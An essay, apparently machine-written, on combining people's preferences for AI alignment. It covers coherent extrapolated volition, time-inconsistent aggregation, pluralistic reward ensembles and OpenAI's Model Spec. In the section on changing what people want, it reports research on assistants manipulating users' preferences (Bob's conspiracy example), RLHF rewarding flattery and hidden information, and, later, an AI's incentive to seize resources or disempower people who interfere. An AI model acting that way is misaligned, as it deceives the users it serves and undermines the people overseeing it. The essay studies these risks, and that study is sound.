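Developers could aggregate *informed preferences*, which are those people can actually form using accurate information and careful judgment. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends an account of welfare based on these preferences. Fumagalli calls untenable any account based on *ideal preferences*, which are those people would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought.

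We also have to ask what the informed self would want for the actual person, not for himself. Suppose Tomas, if he knew everything about wine, would want a rare bottle for himself. He might still recommend a cheap one for the actual Tomas, who can't taste the difference. Many philosophers therefore treat the informed self as an adviser to the actual person.

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that people who think our desires *make* things good for us have any reason to prefer informed desires. He compares desires to a watch. We charge a watch's battery because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have them rinse their mouth between flavours, even though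 only their own liking determines the answer.

Sobel's reply is convincing for ice cream and for Fred's boxes, where the information leaves the person much as they were, but less so if acquiring the information would turn them into someone else.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he put forward as the goal for a superintelligent AI. The system would try to work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would proceed roughly as follows:

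1. Model people's minds and predict what they would want after these changes, including the effects of talking to and living with one another.
2. Estimate how far to trust each prediction. A prediction has *spread* if it could turn out several ways, and *muddle* if the person's wishes contradict each other. Its *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.
3. Look for *coherence*, which is strong agreement among clear predictions without strong, clear opposition.
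4. Act only on coherent wishes, and require more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one.
5. If the predictions are too chaotic, stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting people. The system finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. His extrapolated volition therefore excludes the murder. The system reaches this result by prioritizing some of Fred's wishes over others, without adding a moral rule of its own.

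Yudkowsky says less about how to combine different people's wishes. He rejects a simple majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If we just added up strengths, the 10% would win only if each of them cared more than six times as much as each person in the 60%. He gives no formula, and any formula that used strength would need a way to compare it between people. Extrapolation changes the preferences that go into an aggregation rule, but the designer still has to choose the rule.

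### Would reflection lead everyone to the same place?

Extrapolation would make that choice less important if people agreed more after reflection. They may not, because the order in which people learn things may affect their conclusions. For factual beliefs, Bayes' rule prevents this, since multiplying the odds gives the same result in any order. Values have no equivalent rule. Suppose Nadia spends one year nursing her father and another working in a refugee camp. If she nurses him first, she may come to find arguments for helping strangers cold. If she starts in the camp, she may come to see family loyalty as favouritism. She ends up with the same information either way, but she may interpret the second year through values she formed in the first.

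In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that idealising people in this way produces too many ideal selves to settle what the actual person should do. A developer could average Nadia's possible future selves, but would then have to decide how to weight them, which is the aggregation problem again within a single person. Yudkowsky's system would treat her case as spread and leave her options open. That is cautious, but if such cases are common, the system will have little to act on. Yudkowsky also wants people's own wishes to decide how the system extrapolates them. This doesn't help if Nadia has no view about which year should come first and each of her later selves approves of the order that produced her.

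Another objection is that nobody could hold all the relevant experience at once. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) called the approach "unworkable". gwern's reconstruction of the argument, in *Against utilitarianism*, distinguishes two kinds of adviser who might learn about possible lives by living them. A *serial* adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all. But some lives depend on ignorance. A villager may be content partly because she has never seen a city, and an adviser who remembers cities can't find out what her contentment is like. An *amnesiac* adviser forgets each life before starting the next. She can experience the villager's contentment, but she may judge the same lives differently at different times, and then something else has to decide between her judgments.

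Connie Rosati raised two related objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity. Only a particular kind of person can fully appreciate either one. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that she might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Choosing an ice cream doesn't raise this problem, because eating liquorice flavour doesn't give you new tastes.

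Rosati also asks why the actual person should care what the adviser thinks. Someone without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because a chocolate-loving version of herself would.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't prove one is impossible. gwern points out that Sobel's argument, as reconstructed, requires an adviser who never makes mistakes. A fallible adviser could still make rough comparisons, as people do when they choose careers. Norlin also suggests asking only what people would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing, which is close to the position Fumagalli defends.

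These replies support modest uses of informed preferences, such as giving annotators the evidence on withdrawal before asking them to compare answers. They give less support to coherent extrapolated volition. Much of today's disagreement will probably remain if people learn only a little more. Larger changes to people might remove more of it, but the people themselves might not recognise or trust the advisers those changes would produce. Yudkowsky recognises this danger, and thinks that in ordinary life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He would also make it much easier for our distant future selves to warn us against things than to direct us towards them.

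The proposal doesn't guarantee that people from different cultures would converge. Mongin's banker and shoemaker understood both lives perfectly and still ranked them in opposite orders. The Muslim and Hindu diners might agree about pork and beef if further knowledge undermined one of their religions, or if a long shared history merged them. Otherwise the system would find no coherent wish about which meat to serve, though it could still choose lentils. The proposal is therefore most useful for options that almost everyone would accept or reject. Yudkowsky's Fred has never heard of AI, but he would certainly object to one that filled the solar system with paperclips.

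### When the system can change what people want

An assistant that talks to someone every day can change their preferences as well as predict them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow.

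The problem gets worse if developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant may then learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely happy with the assistant, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

The standard model of reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function to score each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's *cognitive state*, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state can change between steps, partly because of what the system does. Different versions of the same person can therefore score the same action differently, and the developer has to choose which version's score to use.

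Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He becomes a believer if it does and returns to normal if it stops. Normally, Bob rates each day of this content −100, but as a believer he rates it 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose he rates a day without it 0 in either state. Bob starts out normal, and the system plans three days ahead.

| Whose judgment counts | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracies every day | What the system does |
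|---|---|---|---|
| Bob on each day (present self) | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows them |
| Bob at the start (initial self) | 0 | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob at the end (final self) | 0 | 300 | Shows them |
| Every possible Bob (all selves) | 0 for both | −300 for normal Bob, 300 for the believer | Leaves him alone |

The present-self target rewards manipulation because one bad day leads to two good ones. The final-self target rewards it even more, since the believer approves of the first day in retrospect. Under that target, the system would gain from manipulating Bob even if it planned only one day ahead.

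The initial-self target looks safer only because Bob started out normal. If he were already a believer when the developer learned his preferences, the system would keep him a believer. If he then lost interest by chance, it would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Retraining doesn't necessarily help, because a believer asked again about his preferences will want more of the same.

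The all-selves target requires every version of Bob to find the system's behaviour at least as good as its doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that is Pareto optimal for these versions. Each version of Bob therefore has a veto, as each person does under Adler's unanimity rule for comparing lives.

The same numbers could describe a different story, in which the system offers Bob daily support for giving up alcohol. He hates the support until he has begun, values it afterwards, and relapses if it stops. The system leaves him drinking under the initial-self and all-selves targets and helps him under the other two. No rule that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both stories. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that changing the narrative can make the same influence look desirable, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right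 target.

Developers already choose between these targets, often without intending to. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time targets the present self, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF is closer to targeting the final self, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. Developers target the initial self if they learn a user's preferences once and then train a chatbot to maximise them over long conversations.

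Ignoring later preferences doesn't remove every incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he dislikes the life once he is a poet and scores it at −10 per step.

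Coherent extrapolated volition has the same weakness. Carroll and colleagues class it with targets that treat one set of preferences as correct. Even if the developer has picked the right preferences, the best way to satisfy them may be to change people so that they don't hold those preferences.

They consider three more targets. A system could use the preferences a person would have developed without it, but those may not be good ones, and Derek's ambition still causes trouble. It could instead serve the present self without ever altering how the person's preferences develop, but in most of their examples the only way to do that is to do nothing. Or it could look only one step ahead.

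Planning less far ahead removes some incentives and creates others. A system that plans only for today has no reason to make Bob a believer. But clickbait brings reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result about the present-self target for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

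Pooling people's preferences gives an AI another incentive to change them. Suppose an assistant must give everyone the same kind of answer, and 60 out of 100 users want frank answers while 40 want guarded ones. If each satisfied user counts for 1, frank answers score 60. If the assistant persuades the other 40 to prefer frankness, the score rises to 100. An objective that adds up present satisfaction therefore rewards the assistant for ending the disagreement that the objective was supposed to take into account.

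### When people differ only in patience

A group's preferences can reverse over time even if no member changes their mind. Suppose Ruth and Tomas share an assistant that can give both of them a benefit of 1 today or 1.3 tomorrow. Each day's delay reduces a benefit's value by a tenth for Ruth and by half for Tomas, so their *discount factors* are 0.9 and 0.5. Tomorrow's benefit is worth 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 to Ruth, so she would rather wait. It is worth 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 to Tomas, so he would rather have the benefit today.

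The assistant averages their values. Tomorrow's benefit scores (1.17 + 0.65)/2 = 0.91, which is less than 1, so the assistant gives them the benefit today. Now suppose the same choice is ten days away:

| | Ruth | Tomas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in ten days | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 |
| 1.3 in eleven days | 0.408 | 0.0006 | 0.204 |

The later benefit scores about 1.17 times as high as the earlier one, so the assistant plans to wait. When the tenth day comes, it repeats the first calculation and provides the earlier benefit at once. The decision changes even though Ruth always wanted to wait and Tomas never did. Tomas cares so little about anything ten days away that Ruth's preference decides the plan, but his influence returns as the day approaches.

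Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that this problem arises whenever people who share one stream of benefits differ at all in patience. Every way of combining their utilities that respects the Pareto principle and has no dictator is then *time-inconsistent*, meaning that the group will sometimes abandon its own plans. An earlier abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, adds that this happens even if everyone gets the same utility from each day's benefits. Voting doesn't solve the problem, because it produces intransitive choices.

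The inconsistency also appears when people make such choices for others. In laboratory experiments reported in a working version of the paper, Jackson and Yariv (2011) found that three-quarters of participants acting as social planners favoured the present in this way, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can keep to its plans if it gives up *time invariance*, the requirement that it judge a choice the same way on any date. Ruth and Tomas's assistant could do this by continuing to use the values from the first day, so it would still wait on the tenth. But an assistant that began serving the same two people on the tenth day would pay out at once, so the decision would depend on when the arrangement started.

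*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) works out what this means for AI systems. Reinforcement learning usually relies on *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. Pitis adds two conditions to those of Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. First, what individuals and the group prefer today for tomorrow's choices must match what they will prefer tomorrow. Second, the rule for combining preferences must accept any set of individual preferences and ignore nobody. Pitis proves that, under these conditions, no Markovian reward can combine people's objectives if they may discount the future at different rates.

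The idea behind the proof is that if Ruth is indifferent between two plans and Tomas isn't, the group's preference can depend only on his, so the group has to discount at his rate. If Tomas is indifferent and Ruth isn't, the group has to discount at hers. It can't do both unless the two rates are equal.

Pitis illustrates the problem with one person who has two objectives, play and work. Each day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever 3.20. The person therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But the calculation is the same every day, so they keep playing and end up following the worst of the three plans, playing forever.

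Pitis solves this by multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Starting work is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while one more day of play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the person starts work. The reward now depends on history, but the system must store only one extra number for each objective.

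For Ruth and Tomas, this rule keeps the plan to wait, but after ten days it gives Ruth about 357 times as much weight as Tomas. Tomas loses influence because he is impatient, whereas people lost it under Critch and Russell's rule by making bad predictions. Judged by his preferences on the first day, he gave up very little, but on the tenth day he cares about that day's benefit as much as Ruth does. The rule also bases every later decision on the first day's preferences, even if people's tastes change or new people arrive.

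Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*. At each step, the system mixes the weights it has inherited from the past with fresh ones based on current preferences. In the paper's example, the person gradually comes to value playing once every ten days instead of every day. The results depend on how much of the mix comes from the past:

| Share given to inherited weights | What the person does | Value judged on the first day |
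|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays for 1 day, works for 14, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays for 1 day, works for 50, then plays every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays for 1 day, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With a share of 0.9, the plan keeps 97% of the best value available on the first day, and the new taste for occasional play takes effect after about two weeks. The right share doesn't follow from the theorem. In a system with many users, the share would determine how long its first users' preferences continued to govern everyone who came later.

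## What could take the place of a single aggregated objective?

The repairs described so far keep a single scoring rule and change its inputs or weights. Some researchers would instead give up the single rule. Their proposals range from a ranking that deliberately leaves some options unranked against each other to a public rulebook that lets users settle most questions for themselves. Each proposal avoids some of the earlier difficulties but still requires a collective choice somewhere, and it isn't always obvious where.

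### Leaving some comparisons open

A hospital that divides its budget between fertility treatment and care for existing patients affects who will exist as well as how well people live. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that no complete ranking handles choices like this acceptably, however well we can measure people's wellbeing. The argument relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. To put numbers on one of them, suppose that any life above 0 is worth living:

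| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people at 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 people at 101 and 400,000 at 0.5 |
| 3 | 401,000 people at 0.8 |
| 4 | 401,000 people at 1 |

World 2 seems at least as good as World 1, because the original people gain and the extra people have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as World 2, because it is perfectly equal and has more total wellbeing. World 4 is better than World 3 for everyone. Yet many people think World 1 is better than World 4, where nobody's life is much better than nothing. These four judgments form a cycle, so every complete ranking contradicts at least one of them. Learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't resolve this, because people's comparisons contain the same conflict.

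Eckersley would let the system leave some comparisons open, which makes its ranking a *partial order*. At least two of the four comparisons must stay open, because a system that accepts the first three judgments has to rank World 4 above World 1 and so can't leave that pair unranked.

The system could instead assign each judgment a probability of being right. Every consistent ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so their probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1. At least one judgment must therefore have a probability of being right of 75% or less.

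The same arithmetic applies to votes. A system could rank one answer above another only when a large enough share of the public agrees. With three answers, requiring more than two-thirds prevents any cycle, including the one that Ruth's, Tomas's and Nadia's groups produced, where each majority was two-thirds. With twenty draft answers, the threshold must be more than 95% to rule out every cycle. A developer with a long list of options therefore needs a rule close to Adler's unanimity rule, which ranks almost nothing.

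A ranking can have gaps even when there is no doubt about which ranking is right. The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. They don't seem equal either, because a slight improvement to one wouldn't settle the matter, as with the earlier choice between political freedom and material security. But they do seem comparable, because Mozart is clearly more creative than a terrible painter. If we improve that painter in small steps until he matches Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that any one step makes the comparison with Mozart impossible.

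Suppose two treatments are on a par for a patient, one of which prolongs life while the other preserves mobility. A system that records them as equal will recommend whichever is $5 cheaper, whereas recording them as on a par provides a reason to leave the choice to the patient.

A system can't always wait for someone to choose. Eckersley's list of possible responses includes doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, and treating the open options as equally good. None of these is ideal. A system that uses probabilities could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for help. With a margin of 20 points, it would ask if it gave the full answer a 50% chance of being best, the guarded answer 35% and a refusal 15%, because the full answer would lead by only 15 points.

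A developer who leaves a comparison open still has to choose a fallback, and that choice can settle the dispute. If the assistant does nothing when Ruth asks about her antidepressant, she gets a refusal, which is Nadia's first choice. If it asks the user, it follows Ruth's own ranking, and if it asks the company, it follows the company's.

Gaps in the ranking can also let a system end up with an option it ranks below the one it started with. Suppose it ranks the full answer with a safety warning above the full answer without one, and leaves the guarded answer unranked against both. It could swap the full answer with the warning for the guarded answer, then swap that for the full answer without the warning. It can prevent this by remembering which options it has given up and refusing any option it ranks below one of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise hold that a system can avoid exploitation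 without preferences that fit a single utility function.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that uncertain objectives would make powerful systems safer, because a system that is sure how events should unfold has more reason to disempower anyone who might interfere. But a partial order can still rank having more money and computing power above having less, since both help with almost any goal. Leaving some outcomes unranked may therefore not be enough to remove the incentive to seize these resources.

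### Several objectives at once

Leaving a comparison open discards information if the developer knows that 55% of people prefer one answer and 45% the other. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep that information by replacing the single reward model with an *ensemble*, a small set of weighted reward models. An ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

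Their fitting method adds one reward model at a time. We can follow it with the 100 annotators from the section on voting rules, of whom 55 ranked the answers A, B, C and 45 ranked them B, C, A:

1. The first model ranks the answers A, B, C, which is the best that one ranking can do. It gives A all the support against both B and C, which is 45 points too much each time.
2. The second model learns from these errors. It has to put A below both rivals without disturbing B's lead over C, so it ranks them B, C, A.
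3. The method then adjusts the weights to 55% and 45%. The ensemble now matches the annotators on all three pairs.

The single Bradley–Terry reward got all three wrong.

Halpern and colleagues prove that, assuming P ≠ NP as nearly all computer scientists do, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble. But they prove that a small ensemble can come close, since halving the permitted average squared error at most roughly doubles the number of models needed. In their experiments, the ensembles had lower error than the best possible single ranking.

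The method doesn't need annotators' names or demographic groups, which is useful because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. But the models may not resemble any real person. Suppose half of all annotators prefer frank answers about medicine and half prefer frank answers about politics. An ensemble is perfectly calibrated if one model favors frank answers on both topics and the other favors guarded answers on both. It is also perfectly calibrated if one model favors frank answers only about medicine and the other only about politics. Both ensembles match the shares of annotators who prefer each answer, so the shares can't be used to tell which ensemble describes real people.

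A calibrated ensemble can also contain a model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues define outliers by how often a model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, compared with the lowest rate any model could achieve. If that lowest rate is 10% and calibration is almost perfect, their theorem implies that models disagreeing with people more than about half the time hold at most a quarter of the weight. The developer can drop them, which introduces an average squared error of up to about 0.06. But if even the best possible model disagrees with people 25% of the time, the same setting puts the cut-off above 100%, and no model counts as an outlier. Removing outliers therefore helps least on contested questions, where a developer would most want it to work. It also means deciding whose views to leave out.

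The developer still has to turn several models into something a user sees. Halpern and colleagues adapt three ways of doing this from a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*:

| Form of pluralism | What Ruth receives | What someone must decide for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Overton (named after the range of views a society finds acceptable) | Several reasonable answers side by side | Which answers are reasonable |
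| Steerable | An answer from the perspective she asked for | Which perspectives she may ask for |
| Distributional | One answer drawn at random, in proportion to its support | Whose support counts |

The first form suits questions of opinion. It works badly for the antidepressant case, because Ruth gets the dosing schedule if any one of the answers contains it. It doesn't work at all for a driverless car, which can't both swerve and brake in a straight line. Halpern and colleagues also suggest distilling the answers into one consensus statement, but that is aggregation again. The distributional form is the same as the lottery that follows a random person. It has the same advantages for minorities and the same risk of acting on a dangerous view.

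### Personal assistants and their neighbours

The fullest form of steering gives each user a personal reward model. One user supplies far too few comparisons to train a model from scratch, so developers learn a few reward components, such as frankness and caution, from everybody's data and estimate each user's weights on them from a handful of choices. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues warn that personal reward models can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. The 2025 paper on ensembles keeps the number of models small partly for that reason.

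If her assistant's answers affect only Ruth, personalisation removes the need to compare her gains with Tomas's. But many of an assistant's actions affect other people. Suppose 100 people are looking for work, and each can tell an assistant to apply to every employer in the country. A person who does this gains 3 units of utility but lowers the utility of each of the other 99 by 0.1, because employers read every application less carefully. Each person does better by using the feature, whatever the others do. But when all 100 use it, each gains 3 and loses 9.9. They would all prefer a limit, but none of them can create one by changing their own settings.

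Personalised assistants can therefore violate the Pareto principle even if each serves its user perfectly. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue more generally that systems can do exactly what their operators intend and still produce results that are bad for society. Their example is trading software that follows the wording of financial rules but defeats their purpose.

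### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms for its role. Everyone with a stake in that role would negotiate and agree on these norms. A pharmacy's assistant and a novelist's assistant could then follow different norms about dosing schedules without either being mistaken. This avoids using a reward learned in one context to guide behaviour in another. It also gives some protection against manipulation. If the norms forbid an assistant from promoting conspiracy theories to its users, a user's later enthusiasm for them doesn't change what the assistant should do.

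If agreement means that everyone actually consents, each stakeholder has a veto. *Contractualists*, who think moral principles must be justifiable to each person, usually ask instead whether anyone could *reasonably* reject a principle. Someone who refuses out of spite then doesn't block the principle, but someone has to judge which refusals are reasonable.

Many contractualists also refuse to add up small benefits to outweigh one person's serious complaint. Suppose an assistant could reveal a private individual's address, which would give 1,000 curious users 1 unit of utility each and lower the individual's utility by 200. Revealing the address would raise total utility by 800. Such a contractualist would still forbid it, because the individual's complaint of 200 is greater than the strongest complaint on the other side, which is 1. This method avoids summing utilities across people, but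 it still requires comparing them.

Edelman and colleagues discuss systems that would predict agreement by simulating how people would bargain and by working out what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The second test would identify the flood of job applications as a problem. Simulating agreement is quicker than holding a meeting, but it can count people as agreeing when they would refuse if asked.

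In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling treat alignment as a question of how to deal fairly with the claims different people make on an AI system. The right principles are those that come out of a fair procedure, which must be justifiable to people with different beliefs about value. On this account, a person can't defeat a principle just by disliking it, but they might by objecting that the procedure ignored their claim. But procedures can be fair in different ways. Majority voting, a random draw and a search for consensus all treat people alike in some respect, and they can produce different principles from the same public.

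Joel Leibo and colleagues propose an approach that requires less agreement. *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the observation that people behave differently with friends than at the office, and that a comedy-writing assistant should likewise behave differently from a customer-service one. People learn what is appropriate largely from the approval and disapproval of those around them. They can follow the same norm for different reasons, so a community can have a shared standard without shared values. Someone who breaks the norm faces disapproval whether or not they accepted it.

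This fits how people manage to live with deep disagreement, and it allows the Muslim and Hindu diners to agree on lentils without discussing theology. It offers less protection to people with little influence, because a community can disapprove of a minority's harmless habits, and an assistant that learned only what people approve of would learn that disapproval too. The theory also doesn't specify which community's norms apply when a user in one country asks about someone in another.

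### Recording why people care

Edelman and colleagues think preferences leave out too much for people to reach agreement. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, their dispute looks like a difference in taste from the rankings alone. The first group may care about free speech because it helps people find the truth, and the second may want moderation because it protects people's dignity. The groups could argue about those reasons and perhaps reconcile them.

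They propose *thick models of value*, which record how values relate to one another, to the reasons behind them and to social practices. A model of this kind should distinguish a wish for friendship from a compulsion to scroll, though both keep someone on the same website. Their most developed example is *moral graph elicitation*, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues designed:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
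2. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some participants began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they attended to whether the girl could consult mentors with more experience of life, and to how her choice related to her own faith and conscience.
3. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one of these values instead of another in that situation.
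4. An algorithm combines the judgments and identifies the values that the group considers wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair even if their own value didn't win, and those who disagreed have no veto. That is high acceptance for such a divisive subject, though accepting that a process was fair is weaker than agreeing with its result.

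The fourth step is an aggregation rule, and the judgments it combines can form cycles, as votes can. Before anyone compares values, the second step excludes slogans and goals that people pursue only as a means to something else. This keeps out party politics, but a devout participant may say that obeying scripture is itself the value, and that the interview has replaced it with something more acceptable to people outside the faith.

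Edelman and colleagues are most critical of the alternative of writing values down as ordinary text and relying on a language model to interpret them. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" might mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems. They cite OpenAI's Model Spec as an example. The Model Spec already guides the training of widely used systems, whereas thick models, they acknowledge, are still mostly theoretical.

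### A published rulebook

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. They are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values often conflict, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out, and the document doesn't combine them into a score. It gives each rule a level of authority, and the level determines who can change it:

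| Kind of rule | Example | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Don't help anyone make a bomb | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Firm default | Approach questions objectively | A user or developer who explicitly asks for something else |
| Weak default | Tone | A user or developer, even without asking directly |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the hard rules as mostly prohibitions, on such things as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and illegal acts. Users under 18 get additional safeguards. Most other rules are defaults. For example, the model should not be abusive by default, but users can ask it to insult them as a joke. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers who build products on the model can change its behaviour within OpenAI's limits, and users can change it within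 the developers' limits.

The October revision kept this structure. Mowshowitz found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. But the revision made controlling the side effects of the model's actions a default that users can override. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, leaving the model to adapt to people's preferences.

Another passage that Mowshowitz quotes is relevant to coherent extrapolated volition. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may suggest that a user will regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. The model then doesn't have to choose among the user's possible future selves, because the present user decides after hearing the warning.

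The criticism of plain text applies only partly to this document. OpenAI writes that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure, so it adds the levels of authority, lists of considerations for unclear cases, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. These work somewhat like legal precedents, but they can't cover every case, and the model still has to interpret them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

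OpenAI decides what goes into each level. Any employee can propose changes, staff from several departments approve the final text, and the company considers public feedback. In March it explained that it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions for everyone. Hard rules narrow OpenAI's role in judging such questions but don't remove it, because the choice of level settles most of the dispute among Nadia, Ruth and Tomas. If a ban on dosing schedules were a hard rule, Nadia would get her way about Ruth's assistant. If a guarded answer were only a default, Ruth could override it, and Tomas's wish that nobody should receive the schedule would have no effect.

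### Is choosing the norms just aggregation again?

Defenders of aggregation can reply that all these proposals still require a collective choice, but about different questions. Someone must combine people's views about which comparisons to leave open, which perspectives to offer and which rules nobody may override. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues make the same point about the principles in constitutional AI.

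When users can choose their own settings, the fewer of them change the default, the more it works like a single policy for everyone. Suppose 60 of 100 users want frank answers and 40 want guarded ones, but only one in ten of those who dislike the default would change it. A frank default gives 64 people what they want, and a guarded default gives 46. If everyone who disliked the default changed it, all 100 would get what they want under either one.

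The theorems also apply to votes on norms, as the example of the self-contradicting constitution showed, so a developer can't avoid Arrow's theorem by asking the public to rank rulebooks instead of answers.

But choosing a norm can be easier than choosing an answer. Suppose 40 people out of 100 want the assistant to give a dosing schedule to anyone who asks, 35 want it to do so only for adults who turn on a setting, and 25 want a ban. If everyone with an extreme view prefers the setting to the opposite extreme, the setting beats open access by 60 to 40 and the ban by 75 to 25. The choice among answers produced a cycle, but a rule about who may choose can be acceptable to most people. This won't happen for every question, and majority voting is still an aggregation rule.

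A company's rules need not amount to a weighted sum of people's preferences, because the company can choose them without meeting the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. An AI maximizing a weighted sum would accept a small enough risk of helping a bomber in return for enough convenience to other users, while an AI following a hard rule would refuse that trade however great the convenience. But a hard rule can also forbid something everyone affected wants, such as helping a bomb-disposal team build a practice device.

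So the defenders are right that a collective choice remains, but it doesn't have to produce one objective. That choice still needs a justification, and a user who rejects the result needs some remedy. According to Constantin, OpenAI invited people to say where they disagree with its revised document. People who remain unhappy can switch to a competitor such as Microsoft, which published its own rulebook in September 2026. Switching helps Ruth if her assistant is too cautious for her, but it doesn't help Tomas, who objects to what other people's assistants tell them.
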